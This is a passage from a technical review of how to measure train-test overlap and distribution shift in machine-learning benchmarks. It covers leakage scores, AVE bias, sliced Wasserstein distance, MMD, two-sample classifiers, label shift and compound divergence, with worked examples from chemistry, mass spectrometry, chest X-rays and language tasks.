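| 0.50 to 0.75 | 60% | 93.7 | 5.1% | 87.1 | 28.7% | 92.7 |
| 0.75 and above | 30% | 96.7 | 0.9% | 78.5 | 3.5% | 96.8 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the measured overlap from 90% to 30% for ChEMU and from 32% to 3.5% for SST-2.

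Scores for each similarity band show whether the overlap matters for a particular model, but scores from small bands can be misleading. The top band of BC2GM has only 47 sentences, and its low score comes mostly from six that have exact copies in the training set. The model apparently did badly on these even in training. When Elangovan and colleagues divided the test sets into four equal groups, the BC2GM score rose steadily with similarity, from 75.4 to 85.9. Accuracy on SST-2 stayed between 92.8 and 94.1, so this kind of overlap had little effect on that dataset.

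The bands can also differ in their mix of labels. In the fourth dataset, which contains articles about protein interactions, accuracy fell from 85.8 to 77.5 as similarity rose, while F1 rose from 56.4 to 63.0. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that the label mix caused this. Half of the training articles were positive, compared with only 17% of the test articles, and the positive test articles were slightly more similar to the training set.

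### The total similarity between sets

The leakage score of Joeres and colleagues adds up the similarity of every pair of records in different sets, not just that of each test example and its closest neighbour:

$$L(\pi)=\sum_{\{x,x'\}}[\pi(x)\neq\pi(x')]\cdot\mathrm{sim}(x,x')$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the set that contains $x$, and the square bracket is 1 if the two records are in different sets and 0 otherwise. If $x$ and $x'$ are clusters, the formula also multiplies their similarity by the size of each.

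Larger datasets have more pairs, so Joeres and colleagues also give a scaled score between 0 and 1. Their printed formula divides $L(\pi)$ by the sum of $\mathrm{sim}(x,x')$ over all $x$ and $x'$. Taken literally, this counts each pair once above the line and twice below it, which would halve the score. The source code of DataSAIL counts each pair twice in both places, and DataSAIL's *Evaluation of Data Leakage* describes the score as the total leakage divided by the total pairwise similarity. The scaled score is therefore the share of all pairwise similarity that crosses between sets:

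$$L_{\text{scaled}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_{x,x'}[\pi(x)\neq\pi(x')]\cdot\mathrm{sim}(x,x')}{\sum_{x,x'}\mathrm{sim}(x,x')}$$

A random split does not have a score of 1, or even 0.5. In a random 80:10:10 split, two records both land in the training set with probability $0.8^2=0.64$, both in the validation set with probability $0.1^2=0.01$, and both in the test set with probability 0.01. They land in different sets with probability

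$$1-(0.64+0.01+0.01)=0.34$$

A random split ignores similarity, so this probability is the same for similar and dissimilar pairs, and on average 34% of the similarity is between records in different sets. The actual figure is slightly lower because the denominator includes each record's similarity to itself. For 1,000 records with an average similarity of 0.1, it is 0.337. Most of the random splits in DataSAIL's *Other Initiatives* have scores near 0.33, which fits this calculation and not the 0.17 that the printed formula would give.

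For sets with shares $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the baseline is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. This gives 0.32 for the 80:20 split that Joeres and colleagues used in their experiments, 0.34 for 80:10:10, 0.18 for 90:10 and 0.5 for 50:50. A scaled score of 0.20 is therefore good for an 80:10:10 split but worse than random for a 90:10 split. Dividing the score by its baseline makes splits of different sizes easier to compare.

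The score also combines several kinds of overlap. For a random 80:10:10 split, pairs of training and test records contribute only 0.16 of the total 0.34. Pairs of training and validation records contribute another 0.16, and pairs of validation and test records contribute 0.02.

If a user marks a record as "not assigned", the program counts all of its similarity to other records as leakage. Marking a random 5% of the records this way would raise the baseline from 0.34 to 0.40. Before scoring a method that deletes records, such as Lo-Hi, users should therefore remove the deleted records from the data.

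### Why the mean and the total can disagree

Suppose there are 900 training examples and 100 test examples, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.1. Now give every test example one identical twin in the training set. The average similarity between a test example and the training set becomes

$$\frac{899\times0.1+1\times1.0}{900}=0.101$$

It was 0.100 before, so the twins barely change it. The scaled leakage score rises only from 0.178 to 0.180. But the mean nearest-training similarity rises from 0.1 to 1.0, and a nearest-neighbour model could now label the whole test set by copying training labels.

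The total is more sensitive to a broad rise in similarity than to twins. If every pair's similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.15 and there were no twins, the average between the sets would rise by 0.05, about 50 times as much as with the twins. The scaled score would hardly change, because the similarity within each set would rise too. The mean nearest-training similarity would rise only to 0.15, which is far too low to suggest copying.

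The mean and the share above a threshold are therefore much better than the total for finding near-copies. The total can still be useful for comparing splits of one dataset. Joeres and colleagues found that splits with a lower $L(\pi)$ generally produced larger drops in test scores relative to random splits. But splits that lower the total usually also move close neighbours apart, so this doesn't show which change caused the drops.

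### How the similarity function changes the result

Every measure so far depends on the similarity function, and a poor function can indicate overlap where there is none. In SST-2, the training text "good movie" and the test text "it's still not a good movie" express opposite opinions but have a similarity of 100, because the function compares word counts and leaves out common words such as "not".

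The measured overlap also depends on which part of the example the similarity function compares. In BC2GM, the mean similarity was 33 for whole sentences but 71 for the gene names in them. BERT's recall rose from 81.1% in the lowest band of sentence similarity to 90.6% in the band from 0.50 to 0.75, but overlap in gene names raised it only from 84.5% to 87.8%. Elangovan and colleagues point out that a method based on a dictionary of names could benefit much more from repeated names. A useful similarity function therefore compares the features that the model can exploit.

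Comparing protein sequences can miss a close match in three-dimensional structure. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two protein structures, 1P1N and 3U92. Their sequence identity is only 53%, but their TM-score, a measure of structural similarity on which 1 means identical, is 0.93. Both bind the same small molecule in a similar position, so the measured binding of one is a good guide to that of the other.

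Stricter similarity limits don't fully prevent leakage. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* filters its data with limits of 80% sequence identity for proteins and 0.8 Tanimoto similarity for the molecules that bind to them, but acknowledges that very similar bound structures can still appear in both training and test data. It also concludes that no threshold would remove all the leakage from its dataset while leaving enough data for training.

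For molecules, DataSAIL's built-in similarity measure compares the fingerprints of the scaffolds. Aspirin and ibuprofen therefore count as identical because they share a scaffold, although their side chains differ. This measure suits a test on new scaffolds but would greatly overstate the overlap for a model that has to predict the effect of changing a side chain. Joeres and colleagues let users choose the similarity function and say that it should reflect the intended use.

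Money-Kyrle and colleagues found a similar problem when they filtered their pretraining data. They first removed every molecule with a Tanimoto similarity above 0.5 to any benchmark molecule, then raised the limit in steps to 1.0, keeping the pretraining set at 462,189 molecules. The share of the benchmark's substructures that also occurred in the pretraining data hardly changed. Even the strictest filter removed only familiar combinations of substructures and left almost all the substructures themselves in the data.

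Money-Kyrle and colleagues found that looser limits did not clearly improve test scores on five of the six tasks they examined. The exception was a task on binding to human plasma proteins, but its scores are noisy because it has only 194 molecules. The researchers suggest that, for this kind of pretraining, coverage of substructures may matter more than the similarity of whole molecules.

### AVE bias: taking the labels into account

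A training example close to a test example helps a nearest-neighbour model if the two have the same label and can cause errors if they don't. *Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization* (Wallach and Heifets, 2017) therefore uses the labels in its measure, the asymmetric validation embedding (AVE) bias. The measure applies to molecules labelled active or inactive against a target, usually a protein.

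Their original formula calculates the share of test molecules with a training neighbour within a given distance, and averages this share over 101 distances from 0 to 1. Davis, Mcloughlin and colleagues (2020), in *Split Optimization for Protein/Ligand Binding Models*, show that the result is almost the same as a much simpler expression. Let $s_A(x)$ be the similarity of a test molecule to the nearest training active, and $s_I(x)$ its similarity to the nearest training inactive. Then

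$$B\approx\underset{\text{test actives}}{\mathrm{mean}}\bigl[s_A(x)-s_I(x)\bigr]+\underset{\text{test inactives}}{\mathrm{mean}}\bigl[s_I(x)-s_A(x)\bigr]$$

A positive bias means that test molecules tend to be closer to training molecules of their own class. Suppose a test active has similarities of 0.9 to the nearest training active and 0.5 to the nearest training inactive, and a test inactive has similarities of 0.8 to the nearest training inactive and 0.4 to the nearest training active. The bias is $(0.9-0.5)+(0.8-0.4)=0.8$. If all four similarities were 0.3 lower, the bias would still be 0.8 and a nearest-neighbour model would still label both molecules correctly. A rule that allowed no similarity above 0.7 between training and test molecules would accept this second test, even though it is easy.

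Wallach and Heifets found that, in all the benchmarks they examined, models scored higher on targets with more bias. Across 560 targets from one collection, the bias accounted for 71% of the variance in a random forest's AUC, even though the designers had split the data by single-linkage clustering. The relation also held for 21 targets at the drug company Merck, after test actives too similar to any molecule in the public database that supplied the training data were removed. The test inactives came from the same database, so this filter did not reduce the similarity between test and training inactives.

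Wallach and Heifets interpret this relation as a sign of memorisation. But molecules that bind the same protein often resemble each other, and a good model should learn from that. So a high bias can also mean the task is easy to learn.

Another of their experiments is stronger evidence. They replaced a target's training actives with actives for a different protein, leaving out any that resembled the original target's actives. A random forest should then have done no better than chance, but its average AUC over 90 pairs of targets was 0.59, and for the pairs with the most bias it was above 0.9. In those cases, the model must have relied on general differences between the active and inactive molecules in the data, since its training set contained no actives for the original target.

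### Problems with minimising AVE bias

Wallach and Heifets also proposed choosing the split that brings the bias close to zero. Davis and colleagues object that the bias's two terms can cancel out. If the actives' term is −0.4 and the inactives' term is +0.4, the bias is 0, but the test actives are closer to training inactives than to training actives, so a model will tend to misclassify them. The terms did offset each other in MUV, a benchmark built to be free of such bias, where the actives' term was negative for all 17 targets and the inactives' term was about 0.4. But with a simpler fingerprint, close to what MUV's designers had used, the actives' term was near zero.

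Davis and colleagues minimised the bias on 81 datasets in which about 3% of the molecules were active. On 21 of them, a random forest then did worse than random guessing. They propose the VE score, which squares the two terms, adds them and takes the square root, so that a negative term can't offset a positive one. In the example above, this gives 0.57 instead of 0. When they minimised this score instead, the random forest did worse than guessing on only one dataset. They also suggest leaving the split alone and giving less weight to test molecules that are much closer to their own class than to the other.

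Scores on a low-bias split may also be a poor guide to performance on new kinds of molecules. Sundar and Colwell (2019) tested whether models trained on such splits generalise better in *The Effect of Debiasing Protein–Ligand Binding Data on Generalization*. According to Sundar's project page, *Protein/Ligand Binding*, minimising AVE bias did not improve generalisation or give an accurate measure of it, and they recommend a test set far from the training data instead. Davis and colleagues also found almost no benefit on distant molecules, where scores rose by only 1–2% on average.

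A low bias doesn't rule out near-copies either. LIT-PCBA, a virtual screening benchmark with 15 targets, used AVE to make its split. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (Huang, Knight and Naprienko, 2025) reports that 2,491 inactive molecules appear in both the training and test sets when stereochemistry is ignored. For one target, ALDH1, it also reports 323 pairs of active molecules, one from the training set and one from the test set, with a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.6.

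Huang and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the benchmark is fundamentally compromised. The shared inactives make up less than 1% of the test inactives, and the 323 pairs involve at most 24% of ALDH1's test actives. Their main argument is that ranking molecules by similarity to the nearest training active had the same median score as two advanced neural encoders. All three medians come from the same target, on which each method found one of 24 actives among its top 1% of molecules. On average over the targets, both encoders did better than the similarity ranking.

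The near-copies are still a problem, and AVE bias is too coarse to detect them. Suppose that for 1% of the test inactives, the nearest training inactive has a similarity of 0.4. Adding identical copies of those test inactives to the training set would raise the bias by only $0.01\times0.6=0.006$. Wallach and Heifets treat a split with an AVE bias of 0.02 as unbiased, so a designer who uses AVE should search for near-duplicates separately.

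## Measuring how far the test distribution lies from the training distribution

Overlap measures compare each test example with its neighbours in the training set, whereas measures of distribution shift compare the two sets as wholes. A test set with no near-copies of training examples can have almost the same mix of examples as the training set, or a completely different one. Three common measures of this difference are the Wasserstein distance, the maximum mean discrepancy and the two-sample classifier.

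### Eight points on a line

The points 0, 0.1, 1, 1.1, 2, 2.1, 3 and 3.1 form four pairs of near-duplicates. Pair 0 contains 0 and 0.1, pair 1 contains 1 and 1.1, and so on. Half of the points go to the training set and half to the test set.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the test points would have to move to land on the training points. For two sets of $n$ points,

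$$W_1(A,B)=\min_{\sigma}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert a_i-b_{\sigma(i)}\rVert$$

where $\sigma$ is a way of pairing the points of one set with those of the other. On a line, sorting both sets gives the best pairing, which is how Money-Kyrle and colleagues could compare two lists of similarities. If pairs 0 and 2 go to training, the training points are 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the test points are 1, 1.1, 3 and 3.1. Each test point has to move by 1, so the distance is 1.

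Whether a distance of 1 is large depends on the data, so the normalised shift divides the distance by its average over random splits. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight points for training, and the average Wasserstein distance across these splits is 0.731.

| Training set | Mean distance to nearest training point | Wasserstein distance | Normalised shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point from each pair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
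| Pairs 0 and 2 | 0.925 | 1 | 1.37 |
| Pairs 0 and 1 | 1.45 | 2 | 2.73 |

The last two splits both keep all near-duplicates together, but one causes twice as much shift as the other. A designer who only wants to stop a model from copying labels should train on pairs 0 and 2. Training on pairs 0 and 1 makes sense only if the model will have to extrapolate to larger values in use.

The first split has a normalised shift far below 1, so its two sets are more alike than those of a typical random split. They match this closely only because every test point has a twin in the training set, so a low shift can't show that a split is free of leakage.

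### Slicing the distance in many dimensions

An encoder's vectors can have hundreds or thousands of numbers each, and the vectors have no natural order to sort by. A program can still search for the best pairing, but the result is unreliable because, in many dimensions, even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. As the sample size $n$ grows, the gap between them shrinks only at a rate of about $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the gap takes 1,024 times as much data. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) describes this rate as dramatically slow.

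The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids the problem by going back to the line. It has three steps:

1. Pick a random direction and project every vector onto it, which leaves one number per example.
2. Compute the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the two lists of numbers.
3. Repeat this for many directions and average the results.

For $L$ directions $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L$, the formula is

$$SW_p(A,B)=\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}W_p(\theta_l A,\theta_l B)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

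where $\theta_l A$ is the list of projections of $A$. With $p=1$ this is a plain average, while $p=2$ gives more weight to long moves.

According to *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2019), the sampling error of the sliced Wasserstein distance with $n$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any number of dimensions, under a mild condition on the data. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that the sliced distance over all directions is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle slicing loses no differences.

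However, the raw distances are hard to compare between encoders, because they depend on the number of dimensions. Suppose the test set is a copy of the training set, moved by 1 in some direction. The projected distance ranges from 1 along that direction to 0 at right angles to it. Its average over all directions is 0.64 in two dimensions but only about 0.02 in 1,792, where most directions are nearly at right angles to the move. Dividing by the value for random splits largely cancels this effect.

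### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarities within the sets with similarities between them. It needs a kernel $k$, which is a similarity function that meets certain mathematical conditions. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the definition, which goes back to Gretton and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

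Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the training distribution $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the test distribution $Q$. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. The last term is the average similarity between the training and test sets. The leakage score of Joeres and colleagues also depends on this average, but MMD compares it with the similarity within each set.

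A popular choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2h^2)$. Its bandwidth $h$ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. The eight points show how much depends on it. These are the values of MMD², counting each point's similarity to itself:

| Training set | $h=0.05$ | $h=1.1$ | $h=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point from each pair | 0.43 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
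| Pairs 0 and 2 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.010 |
| Pairs 0 and 1 | 0.57 | 1.12 | 0.039 |

With a bandwidth of 0.05, points in different pairs have almost no similarity, so MMD cannot distinguish a test set near the training set from one far away. With a bandwidth of 10, MMD mainly measures the difference between the two averages. If pairs 0 and 3 go in the training set and pairs 1 and 2 in the test set, both averages are 1.55, so MMD² is only 0.0003, although the Wasserstein distance is 1.

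The bandwidth is usually set to the median distance between all pairs of points, which is 1.1 here. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) tried six bandwidths on simulated data. The median detected a difference about as well as the best fixed value, while bandwidths of 0.1 and 10 did noticeably worse.

Like the sliced Wasserstein distance, MMD has a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, according to *Geometry and analytic properties of the sliced Wasserstein space* (2023). MMD has the advantage of working directly with a similarity function such as Tanimoto similarity, without an encoder. But its values have no natural unit, so an MMD² of 0.19 can't be read as the average distance that points have to move, as a Wasserstein distance can.

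### The two-sample classifier

A two-sample classifier learns to tell training examples from test examples. Its labels are 0 for every training example and 1 for every test example, in place of the original labels. If it does no better than guessing on examples held out from its own training, it has found no difference between the sets. The standard reference is Lopez-Paz and Oquab's *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). Competitors on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, call the technique "adversarial validation". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that they use it to find which features differ between the training data and the data that decide the ranking.

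Accuracy is misleading when the training and test sets have different sizes. If 90% of the examples are training examples, a classifier that always answers "training" is 90% accurate. Its AUC is still 0.5, because it gives every example the same score and so ranks them no better than chance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that every classifier has an AUC of 0.5 when the two distributions are the same, whatever the sizes of the sets.

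With equal weight on the two sets, accuracy has a precise meaning too. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, relate it to total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If $a^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible classifier, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=2\left(a^\star-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

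Suppose the best classifier is 80% accurate. The total variation is then 0.6, so there is some kind of example whose share differs by 60 percentage points between the sets. Medical and vision papers often give the proxy A-distance instead:

$$d_A=2(1-2\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's error, averaged over the two sets. An error of 20% gives $d_A=1.2$, which is twice the total variation. The scale runs from 0 for sets that the classifier can't tell apart to 2 for perfect separation.

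The classifier is rarely optimal, so its accuracy and AUC give only a lower bound on the difference between the two sets. An AUC of 0.5 may mean that the sets are alike or that the classifier is too weak. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) recommends cross-fitting, in which the examples take turns as training and held-out data. The classifier then learns from more of the examples than with a single split, which usually brings its AUC closer to the true value.

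The simplest two-sample classifier uses one feature. Oga and colleagues report that a held-out molecule is heavier than a training molecule 88.1% of the time, which is the AUC of a classifier that uses only mass. In Enveda-180, the median mass was 329 daltons in training and 384 in the held-out data, a large gap given that half of all molecules fall within a range of 44 daltons. An advantage of using a single feature is that it shows which property differs between the two sets, which a high AUC from a neural encoder does not.

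All three methods can also produce a p-value, but as with overlap, it is a poor measure of how far apart the sets are. Lu and colleagues tried several tests on pairs of artificial datasets. The classifier's accuracy was 53.1% for a pair that differed in a small region and 64.9% for a pair that differed much more, but the MMD and Wasserstein tests each gave a p-value of 0.016 for both pairs.

### The shift caused by splits of mass spectra

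Krzakala and colleagues used the sliced Wasserstein distance to compare six ways of splitting MassSpecGym. They encoded each spectrum $s$ with DreaMS and its molecule $m$ with MolDeBERTa, two pretrained neural networks, and scaled each vector to length 1 so that both halves would count equally:

$$F(s,m)=\left(\frac{\mathrm{DreaMS}(s)}{\lVert \mathrm{DreaMS}(s)\rVert},\ \frac{\mathrm{MolDeBERTa}(m)}{\lVert \mathrm{MolDeBERTa}(m)\rVert}\right)$$

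The joined vector has 1,024 + 768 = 1,792 numbers. They then computed the normalised shift with 100 random projections:

$$\mathrm{Shift}=\frac{SW(\text{train},\text{test})}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{random splits}}\left[SW(\text{train},\text{test})\right]}$$

They repeated the calculation with two simpler encoders. One counts a spectrum's peaks in narrow mass bins, and the other is an ordinary molecular fingerprint.

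| Split | DreaMS, MolDeBERTa | DreaMS, fingerprint | Bins, MolDeBERTa | Bins, fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity (InChIKey) | 4.44 | 4.99 | 4.00 | 4.71 |
| Formula | 4.98 | 5.71 | 4.65 | 5.19 |
| Scaffold | 8.51 | 9.76 | 7.01 | 9.24 |
| MCES | 15.89 | 11.95 | 12.41 | 9.10 |
| Scaffold histogram | 18.42 | 17.66 | 15.12 | 15.22 |

MassSpecGym introduced the MCES split. The scaffold histogram split, from the work on DreaMS, is a stricter scaffold split that summarises each scaffold as a coarse histogram and keeps all molecules with the same histogram together.

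The order of the splits is the same for three of the four pairs of encoders. With bins and fingerprints, the scaffold and MCES splits change places, but their values, 9.24 and 9.10, are too close to rank, since the scaffold value varied by about 1 between splits. The sizes of the gaps are less stable than the order. The MCES split has almost twice the shift of the scaffold split with the two neural encoders, but about the same shift with the two simple ones.

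The order of the two strictest splits is also uncertain. The scaffold histogram value of 18.42 has a standard deviation of 5.62 over five splits, so some of them probably caused less shift than the MCES split. Recomputing the MCES split was too computationally demanding, so Krzakala and colleagues only swapped its validation and test sets. Its small standard deviation of 0.75 is therefore a poor guide to how much a new MCES split would differ.

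Krzakala and colleagues recommend the formula split partly because of the table. They consider values of 4 to 5 a reasonable compromise, and the formula split causes little more shift than the less strict identity split. They also argue that molecules met in practice should resemble the training data. This is plausible, but they did not measure how far the spectra that laboratories need to identify lie from that data, and the table can't show how much shift is right.

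### Why the same shift looks larger in a larger dataset

The normalised shift has a weakness that comes from its denominator. Two random samples from one distribution never match exactly, and the mismatch shrinks as the samples grow. For a single projection with a bell-shaped distribution and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average Wasserstein distance between random training and test sets is about

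$$1.3\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{train}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}}$$

A real shift does not shrink in this way. If the test distribution lies 0.3 standard deviations from the training distribution, the measured distance stays near 0.3 however much data there is. With an 80:20 split, the ratio behaves as follows:

| Examples in the dataset | Distance for a random split | Distance for the shifted split | Normalised shift |
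|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.3 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 29 |

With a hundred times as much data, the same shift gives a value ten times as large. Splits within MassSpecGym can still be compared with each other because they share one denominator, but values from datasets of different sizes can't be compared directly. SpectraVerse has 488,797 spectrum-molecule pairs and MassSpecGym has 231,104, so an equally strong shift would have a value about 45% higher in SpectraVerse.

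Related records distort the ratio in a similar way. The random baseline for MassSpecGym assigns spectra individually, while every other split keeps all spectra of a molecule together. Keeping them together leaves fewer independent units, so the sets differ more by chance. If every molecule had $k$ very similar spectra, splitting by molecule at random would raise the distance by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$, even without any chemical difference between the sets.

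This may explain the whole value for the identity split. MassSpecGym has 28,936 molecules with an average of eight spectra each, which would give a ratio of $\sqrt{8}\approx2.8$. But molecules with many spectra have a stronger effect, so $k$ should be averaged over spectra rather than molecules. Krzakala and colleagues give an average of 19, which is too high for an average over molecules but could be an average over spectra. If it is, the expected ratio is $\sqrt{19}\approx4.4$, close to the 4.44 in the table, and the identity split would cause no more shift than a random choice of molecules.

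A fairer baseline for such data would assign whole molecules to training or test at random. Dividing by the identity split's 4.44 gives a shift of 1.1 for the formula split, 1.9 for the scaffold split, 3.6 for the MCES split and 4.1 for the scaffold histogram split. With the eight points, too, choosing two whole pairs at random raises the average distance from 0.731 to 1.33, so training on pairs 0 and 2 causes less shift than a typical split that keeps the pairs together.

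There are three ways to make values from different datasets easier to compare:

- **Subsamples of a fixed size.** Draw, say, 2,000 training and 500 test examples from each dataset, compute the ratio, and average it over many draws. In the example above, the normalised shift would be about 4.7 for any dataset large enough to supply the samples. The drawback is that small shifts disappear in the noise.
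- **Raw distances.** Report the distance for the split and for the random baseline separately, along with the sizes of the sets. Readers can then see whether a large ratio comes from a large shift or a small denominator. Raw distances are only comparable if they come from the same encoder.
- **The AUC of a two-sample classifier.** The AUC of the best possible classifier depends only on the two distributions. More data helps a real classifier to approach that value, but can't push it higher. For very different sets, however, the AUC is close to 1 and no longer shows which of two splits causes more shift.

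Oga and colleagues found that the difference in mass widened as their library grew. This is a real change in the split, because the AUC has no shrinking denominator.

### A test set without near-copies that still differs

In a dataset of children's chest X-rays, the overlap between the training and test sets is close to zero, but the shift between them is large. Kermany and colleagues released the dataset in 2018, and its official split has 5,216 training, 16 validation and 624 test images, each labelled as normal or pneumonia. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) checked both the overlap and the shift in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*.

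To measure the overlap between the training and test sets, they shrank each image to 64 × 64 grey pixels and computed the correlation between images. No test image had a correlation of 0.98 or more with a training image, and only 14 of the 624 reached 0.95. An ordinary image hash was useless for this task because all chest X-rays have much the same layout, so it flagged about 93% of the test set.

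For the shift, they encoded the images with ResNet-50, a standard image network, and trained a simple linear classifier to tell the training images from the official test images. They did this for all images together and for each diagnosis separately:

| Comparison | AUC | Proxy A-distance |
|---|---|---|
| Training against test, all images | 0.697 | – |
| Training against test, normal images | 0.898 | 1.226 |
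| Training against test, pneumonia images | 0.664 | 0.395 |
| Same images with shuffled set labels | 0.503 | – |
| Their own training against validation images | 0.542 | 0.117 |

The last row is the more useful control. For it, Vangala and colleagues made their own validation set by moving whole patients out of the training data. If a patient has several images, the classifier can learn from one which set the patient is in, and then recognise the patient's other images. A split by patient keeps this clue, which shuffling the labels image by image would destroy. The clue can therefore explain an AUC of about 0.54, but hardly one of 0.898.

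Testing each diagnosis separately also shows that the sets differ in more than their share of pneumonia cases. If that were the only difference, normal training images would look like normal test images, and the AUC within each diagnosis would be close to 0.5. It is not, so the normal images themselves must differ. Vangala and colleagues could not find out why, because the published data do not include information on how or where the images were made.

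The models' errors fit this pattern. All eight pretrained networks in the study recognised at least 96% of the pneumonia images in the test set, but only 56–67% of the normal ones. The shift in the normal images is a likely cause, although the study did not test this directly.

A two-sample classifier that compares only inputs cannot detect a change in how those inputs relate to the labels. Vangala and colleagues showed the effect of such a change by training a model to diagnose pneumonia from properties of the image file alone, such as its dimensions, size in bytes and compression settings. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two diagnoses) was 99.2% in cross-validation within the training data but 49.6% on the official test set, no better than guessing. The relation between the file properties and the diagnosis had changed between the two sets. Researchers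 who pool the images and split them again at random, as some published studies have done, leave this shortcut in both the training and test sets.

### Shift in the labels

Label shift needs its own check, since a measure that sees only the inputs can miss it. For classes, the simplest measure is the total variation between the label shares $p_k$ in training and $q_k$ in the test set:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

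If 10% of the training molecules and 25% of the test molecules are toxic, the label shift is the difference, 0.15. For numerical labels such as solubility, the Wasserstein distance between the training and test labels works well, and it has the same unit as the labels.

Some benchmarks create an extreme label shift on purpose. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) describes a split of 24,935 variants of a protein by fitness, a measure of how well each variant functions. The lower half is for training and the upper half for testing, so every test variant is fitter than the best training variant and the two label distributions do not overlap. This imitates the work of a protein engineer, who wants variants better than any yet measured, but it puts some models at a disadvantage. A random forest, for example, predicts averages of its training labels, so it can't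 predict the correct value for any test variant, although it may still rank the variants usefully.

A distance measured between inputs could easily understate such a shift. Two variants of a protein can differ in one amino acid, and so have almost identical encodings, even though only one of them works.

### New combinations of familiar parts

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduces a measure of shift that separates new words from new combinations of familiar ones. It calls the basic elements atoms and their combinations compounds. A model might learn from "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and then have to answer "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The test questions combine the same atoms into new compounds.

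To compare two frequency distributions $P$ (training) and $Q$ (test), they use the Chernoff coefficient:

$$C_\alpha(P\Vert Q)=\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

The Chernoff coefficient $C_\alpha$ is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. Atom divergence is $1-C_{0.5}$ and compound divergence is $1-C_{0.1}$. The low exponent makes compound divergence depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in the training set. For example, if there are only two compounds, and the first makes up 90% of the test set but 10% of the training set, the compound divergence is only 0.15. If the first is missing from the training set, the divergence is 0.87.

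Keysers and colleagues generated 239,357 questions, mostly about films, with matching database queries as the outputs. Because rules produced every question, the atoms and compounds were known exactly. They then compared several ways of splitting the questions:

| Split | Test output patterns also in training | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
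| By output pattern | 0% | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| By output length | 0% | 0.033 | 0.176 |
| Maximum compound divergence | 2–8% | 0.020 | 0.69–0.71 |

The split by output pattern puts all queries of the same form in one set, much as an identity split does with the spectra of one molecule. No pattern then appears in both sets, and the split adds almost no shift. The maximum-divergence splits allow a few patterns to appear in both sets but make the compounds in the two sets as different as possible. A program builds these splits by adding one question at a time to the training or test set, choosing the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets.

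Keysers and colleagues tested three kinds of neural network that were current in 2019. All three were more than 95% accurate on random splits and less than 20% accurate on the maximum-divergence splits. Across all splits, compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length explained 11–22%. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies compound divergence to kitchen videos, with verbs and nouns as the atoms.

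*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) found the opposite relation between divergence and accuracy. Its experiments use SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice", to test whether a model can use a word or structure in new combinations. The test set stayed the same and the training sets were of similar size, but each successive training set contained a wider range of other words or structures of the same type as the one being tested. This raised both compound divergence and accuracy, and the correlation between the two was 0.94 for new verbs. The paper concludes that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure of how hard a split is.

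The two results are compatible. Keysers and colleagues raised the divergence by removing training examples that resembled the test set, while the later experiments raised it by adding useful variety to the training set. The Wasserstein distance can also rise for either reason. If the training points are 0.1 and 1.1 and the test points are 0 and 1, the distance is 0.1. Adding training points at 5 and 6 raises it to 2.55, although each test point is still 0.1 from its nearest training point.

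## Matching the test set to the data the model will meet

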